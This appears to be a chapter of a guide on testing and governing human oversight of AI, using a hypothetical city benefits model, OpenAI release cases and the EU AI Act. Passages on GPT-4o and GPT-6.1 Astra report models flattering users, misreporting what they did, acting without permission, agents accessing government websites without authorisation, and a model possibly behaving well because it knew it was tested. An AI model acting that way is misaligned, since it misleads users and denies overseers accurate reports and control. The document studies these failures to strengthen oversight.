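These results fit a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. A team can therefore learn a lot before release by comparing files decided by people alone, by the model alone and by both together. If the model alone does best, reviewers need a more specific job than checking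 everything, such as looking for kinds of error the model is known to make.

### Oversight as an excuse

If people often fail to catch errors, a rule that requires human oversight may do harm. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made this argument in 2022 after examining 41 policy documents from around the world. Many of the documents rely on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, but he found little evidence that people can. In his view, requiring oversight creates a false sense of security and lets an agency defend a flawed tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the same suspicion about hospitals, where a human check may add nothing and just persuade people to trust the AI.

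Australia's Robodebt scheme illustrates the danger. Between 2016 and 2019, the government matched welfare recipients' reported income against tax records and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, so the agency could truthfully say that a person had been involved. But according to the EDPS, many staff processed the notices without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number issued over their accuracy.

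Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify the choice and show by experiment that its staff can oversee the tool, and the public should be able to examine the evidence. The aid example supports his proposal. A council that approved a model with a 5 per cent error rate "because reviewers will catch the mistakes" would have relied on a safeguard that raised the number of errors from 8 to 10.8 a day.

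*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence as mixed and cites studies in which operators did find errors, so Green's argument does not show that oversight must fail. The paper also describes a promising division of labour, in which the model proposes a set of answers with a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. The system uses the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, people who had to choose within the set were more accurate. These results still support Green's demand for evidence, because a city can find out whether its own oversight works only by testing it.

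The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone" when that person takes the blame for a failure and so protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver was reportedly watching a television programme on her phone. American investigators also found that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers were paying attention, but prosecutors charged the driver and not the company.

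Planted errors could make this problem worse if managers used them to build a case against individual reviewers. A reviewer who misses 40 per cent of planted errors may be careless, or may be doing as well as anyone could in 9 minutes. If all four reviewers miss the same files, the cause is almost certainly the screen, the training or the time limit. The city should publish results for the whole process and investigate only reviewers who do clearly worse than colleagues on the same files.

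### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues answer both criticisms with four conditions. An overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power (they can make a real difference to the system or its effects), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation and their options), self-control (they can decide on an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (they want to reduce the risk). Sterz and colleagues also require the first three for moral responsibility. An overseer who lacks any of these three is therefore not morally responsible for failing to prevent the harm, and blaming them would be the injustice Elish describes.

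The EDPS adopts the conditions with one change. In place of self-control it lists agency, the authority to override a decision when appropriate, although it discusses distraction and overload elsewhere. Both matter, since a reviewer can have full authority and be half asleep. Its report also includes a case for each condition in which oversight failed. The last column suggests how the city could use planted errors to find out which condition its own reviewers lack:

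| Condition | Where it was missing | What the city could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Polish job centres, where some managers discouraged or banned overriding a profiling system | Errors that reviewers noticed and errors they actually overruled |
| Epistemic access | Basque courts and police, who often lacked the training to interpret a violence-risk score | Catch rates with 9 minutes and with unlimited time |
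| Self-control | The distracted Uber safety driver | Catch rates in the first and last hours of a shift |
| Fitting intentions | Robodebt staff, who worked to targets for debt notices | Catch rates for errors that cost the city money and errors that save it money |

Each comparison divides the planted errors into two groups. With 50 errors in each group, the city could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share of errors caught, so it should begin with the condition it has most reason to doubt.

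Some improvements help with one condition and hurt another. Sterz and colleagues note that people who have to justify their actions may pay closer attention, but may also accept a wrong output to avoid writing a report about overruling it. They also describe a role conflict that arises when overseers use the same system to make decisions. For example, a manager rewarded for hiring the candidates who seem best has a reason to ignore unfair rankings. The city's reviewers have this conflict if their manager counts how many files they finish. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions with workshops and research on job design. It suggests that designers can encourage fitting intentions by making the work satisfying, but cannot stop someone with bad motives.

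The EDPS advises organisations to train overseers on real examples of the system's failures, which research has found can reduce automation bias. It also suggests that, where time allows, overseers record their own judgement before they see the system's. The city does not have time to do this for every file, because deciding without the model takes 14.4 minutes, but it could do so for a daily sample.

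It also recommends the four-eyes principle, in which a second person checks important decisions. The benefit depends on how the two opinions are combined. Suppose the city lets a proposal stand unless two reviewers independently want to overrule it. If each catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overrules 5 per cent of correct proposals, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 36 per cent and wrongly overrule 0.25 per cent. The city then makes about 5.5 wrong decisions a day, compared with 10.8 when one reviewer can overrule alone. Checking about 12 files a second time takes less than two hours. However, more wrongful refusals stand, 5.1 a day instead of 3.2 if all the wrong proposals are refusals. A council that considers wrongful refusals nine times as bad as wrongful grants should let one reviewer overrule a refusal and require two to overrule a grant.

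Two reviewers from the same office will share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller in practice. The second reviewer should not know what the first decided. Sending only overruled files for a second look would reveal the first decision, so the city would have to mix in some accepted ones. The EDPS distinguishes this parallel form of the principle from a sequential one, in which the second person reviews the first one's decision. The sequential form is easier to organise but makes the second person more likely to agree.

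### What remains untested

The four conditions come from philosophical and psychological analysis, not from an experiment comparing overseers who met all four with overseers who did not. Sterz and colleagues explicitly leave aside how effective oversight must be for a given use. The EDPS calls for standard measures of overseers' performance but does not propose a minimum score. It also presents planted threats as a model without reporting a trial of them on decisions about benefits or loans. Screeners can learn the shape of a gun in a suitcase, whereas a wrongful refusal may look like any other refusal. The method will probably measure what reviewers miss in such files, but whether it also keeps them alert is an open question.

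Testing overseers properly is expensive as well. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare experiments with checklists, on which an auditor confirms, for example, that staff have received training and that a stop button exists. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can complete it without learning whether anyone catches errors. An experiment can establish that, but it takes specialist knowledge, the result may not apply to another office, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the two, using an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. For the city, two planted files a day would be a modest version of the experiment that could run indefinitely.

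Both rates also assume that there is a right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that people can reasonably disagree about whether a hiring decision was fair, and the provider's definition of fairness may differ from the deployer's. Unless someone can say which decision was right, it is impossible to prove that the machine led the overseer away from it. They think expert testimony is currently the only workable way to prove automation bias in such cases. A city can avoid part of the problem by choosing its standard before the test, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker also require for unfairness. The results will then show whether reviewers apply that standard, but they can't show whether the city chose the right one.

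At the companies that build the most capable models, a test of human reviewers would cover only a small part of the oversight. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) explain that people at these companies review only a small share of AI agents' activity, usually after other AI agents have reviewed it. For example, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. If the company added five planted flaws to those 50 each week, it would need 20 weeks to collect 100 results. This would show only how well people judge the records that reach them, and the company would have to test separately whether the monitors and filters pass on the right ones.

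## Deciding whether to release the system

By this stage the city has results for its labels, its stop function and its reviewers, and probably a launch date. Somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough to release the system.

### Limits, authority and exceptions

As with the individual test records, the team should set its limits for release before testing begins. It should also state how it will treat uncertain results. Suppose the city accepts a label error rate of up to 5 per cent, and an auditor finds 4 errors in 100 files. The estimate is 4 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval reaches almost 10 per cent. If the city blocked release only when the results proved that the rate was too high, this dataset would pass, and the team would have a reason to test as little as possible. The city should instead require the upper end of the interval to be below the limit, so that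 the team has to collect enough evidence to pass.

One named person should have the power to refuse release, and that person's budget, bonus and deadlines should not depend on the launch. Large developers don't always separate the roles this clearly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The advisers therefore cannot block a release, and the leaders who can are also responsible for revenue. In the city, the chief auditor could decide, since auditors usually report to the council rather than the head of the aid office.

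Refusing to release the system also delays applicants, because the four reviewers leave 60 applications undecided each day without the model. It may therefore sometimes be right to release a system that narrowly misses a limit. Someone senior to the person who refused should then sign a written exception that states which limit the system missed and by how much, why waiting would be worse, what will protect applicants in the meantime, and when the exception ends.

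The record of an ordinary approval should also include the reasons for it. One model is the safety case used in aviation and nuclear power, a structured argument about risk based on evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

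### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, the model's memory of a user and recent data. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

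Before the launch, the standard tests mostly gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery. OpenAI chose to follow the users' response over the testers' impression, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

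The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had relied partly on thumbs-up ratings in both training and evaluating the model. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both. The expert testers' impression was vague, but it did not depend on whether users felt pleased.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored it over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

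OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, invented facts and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block launches. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for flattery before release, to run a trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

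### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during testing. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did badly on tests of alignment, meaning how well it does what people want. It was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

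Both faults make a system harder to control, because an operator cannot correct an action the agent has concealed, and a rule that an agent must ask first does not work if the agent ignores it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls the decision a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. According to Zeff, the company will work on the safety of later models instead.

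Bad behaviour could now stop a launch, as OpenAI had promised in 2025. With the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation that could block release even to its own staff. But the case does not show that OpenAI now trusts people's judgement over test scores, because the researchers' concerns and the alignment scores agreed. The decision is harder when they conflict, as in 2025, when most of the scores were good but some experienced testers were uneasy.

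### Weighing a tester's doubts

The GPT-4o case alone does not justify giving every uneasy tester a veto. The public knows about those doubts because they proved right, but it doesn't know how often OpenAI's testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. Like the city's reviewers, testers have a catch rate and a false alarm rate. A developer can estimate both by recording every objection before launch and comparing it with what happens afterwards.

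A vague objection should at least delay the release while someone tries to turn it into a test. For GPT-4o, testers could have shown the model a poor business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compared how much it praised the plan each time. This would have taken only hours. If nobody can devise a suitable test within, say, five working days, the person who decides on release should accept or reject the objection in writing.

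### What outsiders cannot verify

Users could see GPT-4o's flattery, but they have only OpenAI's account of how strongly its testers objected. They know even less about GPT-6.1 Astra, because nobody outside the company can use it and test it. The explanation that it "didn't quite meet the bar" leaves out where the bar was and whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results. Outsiders also cannot tell from a cancelled public release whether a company's staff still use the model.

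OpenAI's motives are also hard to judge, because safety concerns and political pressure may both have influenced the decision. NPR reports that OpenAI announced it a day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump, and a week after pausing training of its most advanced models. Before that, the company had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

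Even complete test scores would leave doubts. The AI newsletter Transformer notes that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, so it may have behaved well in order to pass. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits each fall short. Outside evaluators generally cannot get the private conversations that OpenAI uses to predict a new model's behaviour. OpenAI researchers have examined whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations, could replace them. Using WildChat could help outsiders check a model they can access, but not one that its developer has shelved.

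### Releasing in stages and withdrawing

A developer can release a system in stages, either by giving it to a few people first or by releasing it widely with some abilities restricted. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers before extending access. A government can also impose stages. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked for access to GPT-5.6 to be approved customer by customer. Use by the developer's own staff is also a stage, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats it separately from research and external deployment.

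A small first stage limits harm but may not reveal rare faults. Suppose a fault in the aid model affects 1 application in 500. If the city starts with 16 applications a day for 20 working days, the fault has only a 47 per cent chance of appearing even once (1 − 0.998³²⁰). Simulation can also miss rare faults. OpenAI says its method of predicting behaviour before release can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day.

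The first group should also resemble the people who will use the system later. If the city began with simple applications, it would learn little about how the system handles irregular earnings. Volunteers for an early trial may also be more enthusiastic than later users.

Before the first stage, the team should rehearse a complete withdrawal, including deciding applications by hand once the model is off. At 14.4 minutes each, 160 applications a day take 2,304 minutes. Each reviewer has 360 minutes a day, so the city needs seven reviewers to keep up, three more than it has.

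### Changes that reopen the decision

An approval applies to one version of a system in one use. The GPT-4o update shows why a developer should not rely on its own estimate of how much a change matters. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The kind of change, not its expected size, should therefore determine what the team retests:

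| Change | Example from the city | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Data or rules | The council raises the income limit | Labels, then the model's proposals under the new rule |
| Model | Developers retrain it or move the threshold for refusals | The model's proposals and the reviewers' performance |
| Surrounding software | A new review screen or application queue | Stops, overrides and the reviewers' performance |
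| People | Two reviewers leave, or time per file falls from 9 to 7 minutes | The reviewers' performance |
| Use | The model starts to propose amounts or handle housing aid | Everything |
| Experience | A stop fails, or successful appeals rise sharply | The affected part, with the model suspended if people could be harmed |

When developers make several changes, they should test them together, because changes that look good alone, as each of OpenAI's did, can still cause problems in combination. Five changes can form 26 combinations of two or more, but the team only has to test the combination it will release.

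A new system prompt belongs in the "model" row. OpenAI used one to reduce GPT-4o's flattery within hours, so a careless edit could presumably do damage just as quickly. In an emergency, a team may have to change the prompt before testing it, but it should set a deadline for the test.

### A release rule for the aid system

The city's rule could fit on one page (all details, limits and results are invented):

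1. The chief auditor decides on release. Nobody in the aid office or at the software supplier can overrule a refusal.
2. The system must meet every limit in the table below. The council approves the limits before testing begins.
3. A written objection from any tester delays release for up to five working days. The auditor must answer it in writing.
4. Only the council can grant an exception. It must publish its reasons, and the exception ends after 90 days. It cannot grant one for a failed stop.
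5. The model starts with 16 randomly chosen applications a day for 20 working days, then handles 80 a day for another 20, then all 160.
6. Before the first stage, staff must complete a withdrawal drill with seven reviewers deciding by hand.
7. Approval ends after one year, or earlier if one of the changes listed above occurs.

The city measured the reviewers' results in a seven-day trial on copies of recent applications. On an average day, the model correctly proposed 100 grants and 52 refusals, and wrongly proposed 8 refusals. Ranges in brackets are 95 per cent intervals.

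| What the city measured | Limit | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed stops, across five conditions | None in 299 | None in 299 | Pass |
| Wrong labels, all files | Upper end below 5% | 3% (1.5–4.5%) | Pass |
| Wrong labels, irregular earnings, after officials decided those files again | Upper end below 5% | 2% (0.8–3.2%) | Pass |
| Planted errors caught | Lower end at least 50% | 60% (50–70%) | Pass |
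| Correct refusals overruled | Upper end below 10% | 18 of 364, or 4.9% (2.7–7.2%) | Pass |
| Correct grants overruled | Upper end below 2% | 35 of 700, or 5% (3.4–6.6%) | Block release |

The limit on planted errors prevents reviewers from meeting both limits on overruling by accepting every proposal. The limit for grants is stricter than the one for refusals because the council considers a wrongful refusal nine times as bad as a wrongful grant. If the reviewers caught half the errors and overruled as many correct proposals as the two limits allow, the daily harm would be 4 × 9 + 2 × 9 + 5.2 = 59.2 units, compared with 72 without review.

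The last result is enough to block release, though averaging all six results could have hidden it. Each day, the reviewers miss 3.2 wrongful refusals, turn 5 correct grants into refusals and turn about 2.6 correct refusals into grants. The daily harm is 3.2 × 9 + 5 × 9 + 2.6 = 76.4 units, which is more than without any review.

The auditor should refuse release until the city has changed the process and tested it again. One remedy, suggested earlier, is to require two reviewers to agree before they overrule a proposed grant. This could cut wrongful overrules to about 2 in 700, but the city needs a new trial with new files to confirm it. To pass, the process can have at most 6 wrongful overrules in 700. This limit comes from an exact calculation, since the simple interval formula is unreliable for such small numbers. The auditor should also see the results of every trial, including the failures,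 because repeated trials make a lucky pass more likely. A process with a true rate of 2 per cent has only about a 1.4 per cent chance of passing a single trial, but about a 13 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten.

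## Assessing human oversight under the EU AI Act

The city adopted its release rule voluntarily, but EU law will soon require much of it. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge who is eligible for essential benefits. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations* lists such decisions among the high-risk uses that organisations most often encounter. The aid model is covered even though the city's reviewers make the final decision. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision, but the aid model's purpose is to influence decisions.

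The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended to July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It does not require anyone to oversee data collection, labelling or training. Those duties come from separate articles on risk management, data, accuracy and quality management. An assessor who looked only at Article 14 would not review the city's label audit, and could approve a model that had learned to refuse people with irregular earnings.

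### When the rules apply

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as the aid model | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as an insulin pump | 2 August 2028 |
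| Older systems whose design changes significantly after the relevant date above | The time of the change |
| Older systems intended for public authorities, even if unchanged | 2 August 2030 |

Machinery follows a separate route. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The later deadline for older systems creates an incentive to launch early. If the city puts the aid system into service in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, it will have until August 2030 to comply. In the 32 months after the rules take effect for new systems, the model would make proposals on about 107,000 applications before it had to comply. A city that wants to protect applicants should therefore meet the requirements from the start.

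### Article 14 item by item

Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider must supply the system in a form that makes each of these possible.

**(a) Understanding and monitoring the system.** Overseers must know what the system can and cannot do, and be able to detect anomalies. A reviewer who knows only that the model is right 95 per cent of the time does not know which files to distrust. A single reviewer also cannot easily spot a fault that affects the whole system. On an ordinary day the model proposes 60 refusals, so each of the four reviewers sees about 15. If a faulty update raised the total to 75, each would see about 19, which could easily be chance. The head of office, who sees the total, would be more likely to notice the rise, because chance alone would keep the total between about 48 and 72 on 95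 per cent of days. The provider therefore has to show the daily total to someone.

**(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** This is the weakest item, since people can know about a bias and still have it. A provider could arguably comply by putting a warning on the review screen. But Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so an assessor has good grounds to also ask for the results of tests with planted errors. No court has decided whether a warning is enough, because the article does not yet apply.

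**(c) Interpret the output correctly.** If the screen shows a score of 0.1 beside a proposed refusal, meaning that about one in ten such applicants are eligible, a reviewer might misread it as low confidence in the refusal. The provider can test for such misreadings by showing reviewers ten sample screens and asking what they conclude from each.

**(d) Disregard, override or reverse the output.** Overseers must also be free not to use the system "in any particular situation". The rule suggested earlier, that two of the city's reviewers must agree before overruling a proposed grant, could conflict with this. The two-reviewer rule seems defensible, because the pair can still overrule any grant and single reviewers in the city's trial wrongly overruled many. The city should still record this reasoning and give someone the power to act alone in an emergency.

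**(e) Intervene or stop.** The system needs a stop button "or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The article sets no time limit, but requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A ten-second stop may be fast enough for the aid model, whose letters wait until the next working day, but too slow for a machine that can injure someone in one second.

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. "Separately" suggests the parallel form of the four-eyes principle, although the text does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. EU or national law can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration,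 border control and asylum if two checks are considered disproportionate. Someone can lose their liberty over a false match in these areas, so the exception removes protection where people may need it most.

### Duties during development

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must eliminate or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A software company that knows its model wrongly refuses people with irregular earnings therefore cannot just tell reviewers to watch for these errors if it could correct the labels. The article covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce, so it would not cover an unfair income rule that the council itself had passed.

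Providers must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The city's table of release limits is a good example, but the Act lets the provider choose the numbers. A company could set a limit that allows 20 per cent of labels to be wrong, then meet it. An assessor should ask who approved each limit and what would happen to applicants if the system only just met it. The city can answer the second question with its earlier calculation, in which reviewers who barely met the limits still reduced daily harm from 72 to 59.2 units.

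According to *EU AI Act Questions and Answers*, by the law firm CMS, Article 10 requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. A label error rate of 3 per cent could meet this standard, since even careful audits leave some errors. A rate of 30 per cent for one group is much harder to defend when officials could correct the files in 52 working days. The provider must also look for biases likely to harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them.

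Looking for bias can require sensitive information. An analyst checking whether the model wrongly refuses disabled applicants more often than others has to know who is disabled, but data protection law restricts the use of health data. The amending regulation added Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias if strictly necessary and if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. The city does not need this permission to compare steady and irregular earners, because income is not a specially protected category.

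Under *Article 15*, the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system resilient to faults, for instance with a fail-safe plan. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later versions. The random sample of applications that officials decide without the model would be good evidence that the city had addressed this feedback loop.

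The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS suggests evidence for these duties in its *Article 15* guide. Its yes-or-no questions include whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed tests under difficult conditions. The list quickly shows which documents are missing, but a provider could answer "yes" to both questions about a model that was right only 60 per cent of the time.

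Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, the procedures and responsibilities through which they keep meeting the other requirements. The part of the article reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya includes record-keeping, incident reporting and an accountability framework. The accountability framework matters most for control because it should establish who can halt a training run or refuse a release. AESIA's *Quality management system guideline* has more pages on this framework than on communication, documentation and resources combined. Providers may scale the system to their size, as long as this does not lower the level of protection.

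The provider collects the evidence in the technical documentation described in Annex IV. This must cover where the data came from, how people labelled them, what oversight measures the system needs, and how accurate it is for particular groups. It must also state what the system is designed to optimise for. With that entry, an assessor could have questioned the American health care algorithm's use of predicted costs instead of medical needs without running any tests. The people responsible must date and sign all test reports, which makes it harder to set a limit after seeing the result. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

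### The deployer's duties

Under Article 26, the city must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is stricter than the Act's general duty on AI literacy, which since July 2026 has required organisations to support their staff's knowledge of AI but not to guarantee any particular level.

Article 26 does not mention review time, but the provider's instructions can. Suppose the software company finds that reviewers need 12 minutes per file to catch enough errors, and makes this a condition of use. The city would then need six reviewers instead of four for its 160 daily applications (160 × 12 / 360 = 5.3). Alternatively, it could use the model for fewer applications, since the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. If the instructions don't specify a review time, the city has to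 find out for itself that its reviewers have too little.

The city must monitor the system and tell the provider about problems. If it has reason to believe that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform both the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. It must also report serious incidents immediately. These include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a pattern of discriminatory refusals could qualify even if nobody was physically harmed. The duty to suspend is another reason to keep enough staff who can decide applications by hand.

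Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months would be too short for the city if appeals take longer, or if an analyst wants to compare a full year of overrides with the payments that followed. Data protection law may limit how long the city can keep personal details, so the city should decide in advance which fields it needs.

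As a public authority, the city must also register its use of the system in an EU database, and may not use a system that the provider has not registered. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in making decisions about them. Before the city first uses the system, Article 27 requires it to assess the effects on fundamental rights and to describe how it will carry out human oversight. The amended text lets the city refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same passages.

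Deployers often overlook these duties. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists "That is the vendor's job" as the first misconception. It advises organisations to have evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and how they escalate problems.

A deployer can also become the provider, for example by substantially modifying a high-risk system or adapting a general chatbot to decide who gets aid. The original provider must then share documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A city planning to build on someone else's model should check for such a clause before signing the contract, because it may otherwise have to prove the safety of a model it cannot examine.

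### Conformity assessment step by step

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the requirements. The first step is to establish which procedure applies. Article 43 and the amending regulation distinguish these cases:

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, including aid, hiring and credit decisions | The provider itself |
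| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as an insulin pump | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments. When police, immigration or asylum authorities intend to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For regulated products, the AI assessment is part of the ordinary product assessment. If the product law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following standards, it may do so only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

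The provider of the aid system would assess it internally. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the procedure, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists the formalities that follow:

1. Check the quality management system against Article 17.
2. Examine the technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the requirements, including Articles 9, 10, 14 and 15.
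3. Check that the actual design, development and plans for monitoring match the documentation.
4. Sign an EU declaration of conformity, attach the CE marking and register the system.

If a notified body is involved, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Under Annex VII, it also keeps the quality management system under surveillance after approving it. It can demand further tests, or run its own if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests.

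Internal assessment is cheaper and quicker, but nobody outside the provider has to examine the aid system before it affects applicants. If the city builds the model itself, it is the provider, the deployer and the assessor. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses if internal assessment proves ineffective. Until then, the city could hire an outside assessor, or at least give the job to its chief auditor, who already decides on release.

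A substantial modification, which requires a new assessment, is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the aid model starts to propose amounts as well as eligibility, its purpose has changed. Nightly updates need no new assessment if the provider described them and their effects on performance in the original documentation. An update procedure with a fixed limit on how many proposals may change would be easier to describe in advance than open-ended learning.

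Staffing changes do not count as modifications of the system. If two of the four reviewers leave, or the time per file falls from 9 minutes to 7, the declaration of conformity remains valid even though oversight may be much worse. Only the deployer's duties under Article 26 cover such changes, so the city should retest its reviewers without waiting for a new assessment.

### What the standards add

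The Act describes the results that systems must achieve in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these at the Commission's request. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, products that follow it gain a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not use them must describe its own solutions in detail and justify them.

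The first standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after its citation in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard has good evidence that its procedures meet Article 17. Following it creates no presumption that anyone can stop the aid model or that the model's reviewers catch errors, because a company could have excellent procedures for recording its decisions and still sell a system with a poor override.

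The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft and has no legal effect. Its public enquiry, which was open to comments from outside the standards bodies, ended on 7 October 2026. DIN says it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it will be more useful to a software company than to a city that only uses such a system. Two related drafts went out for comment in May 2026: prEN 18229-1, on logging, and prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

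After an enquiry, the committee has to work through the comments and approve a final text. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee planned strict time limits for handling comments. EN 18286 was cited in the Official Journal almost a year after its enquiry began at the end of October 2025. If the oversight draft takes as long, it will be cited around the end of July 2027, four months before the rules apply to Annex III systems. That leaves little time to redesign a review screen, so providers should not wait for the standard. They can use guidance such as AESIA's *Human oversight guideline*, which may persuade an assessor but creates no presumption of conformity.

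For biometric systems, a delay would also change who does the assessment. A provider can choose internal assessment only if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise, it must use a notified body.

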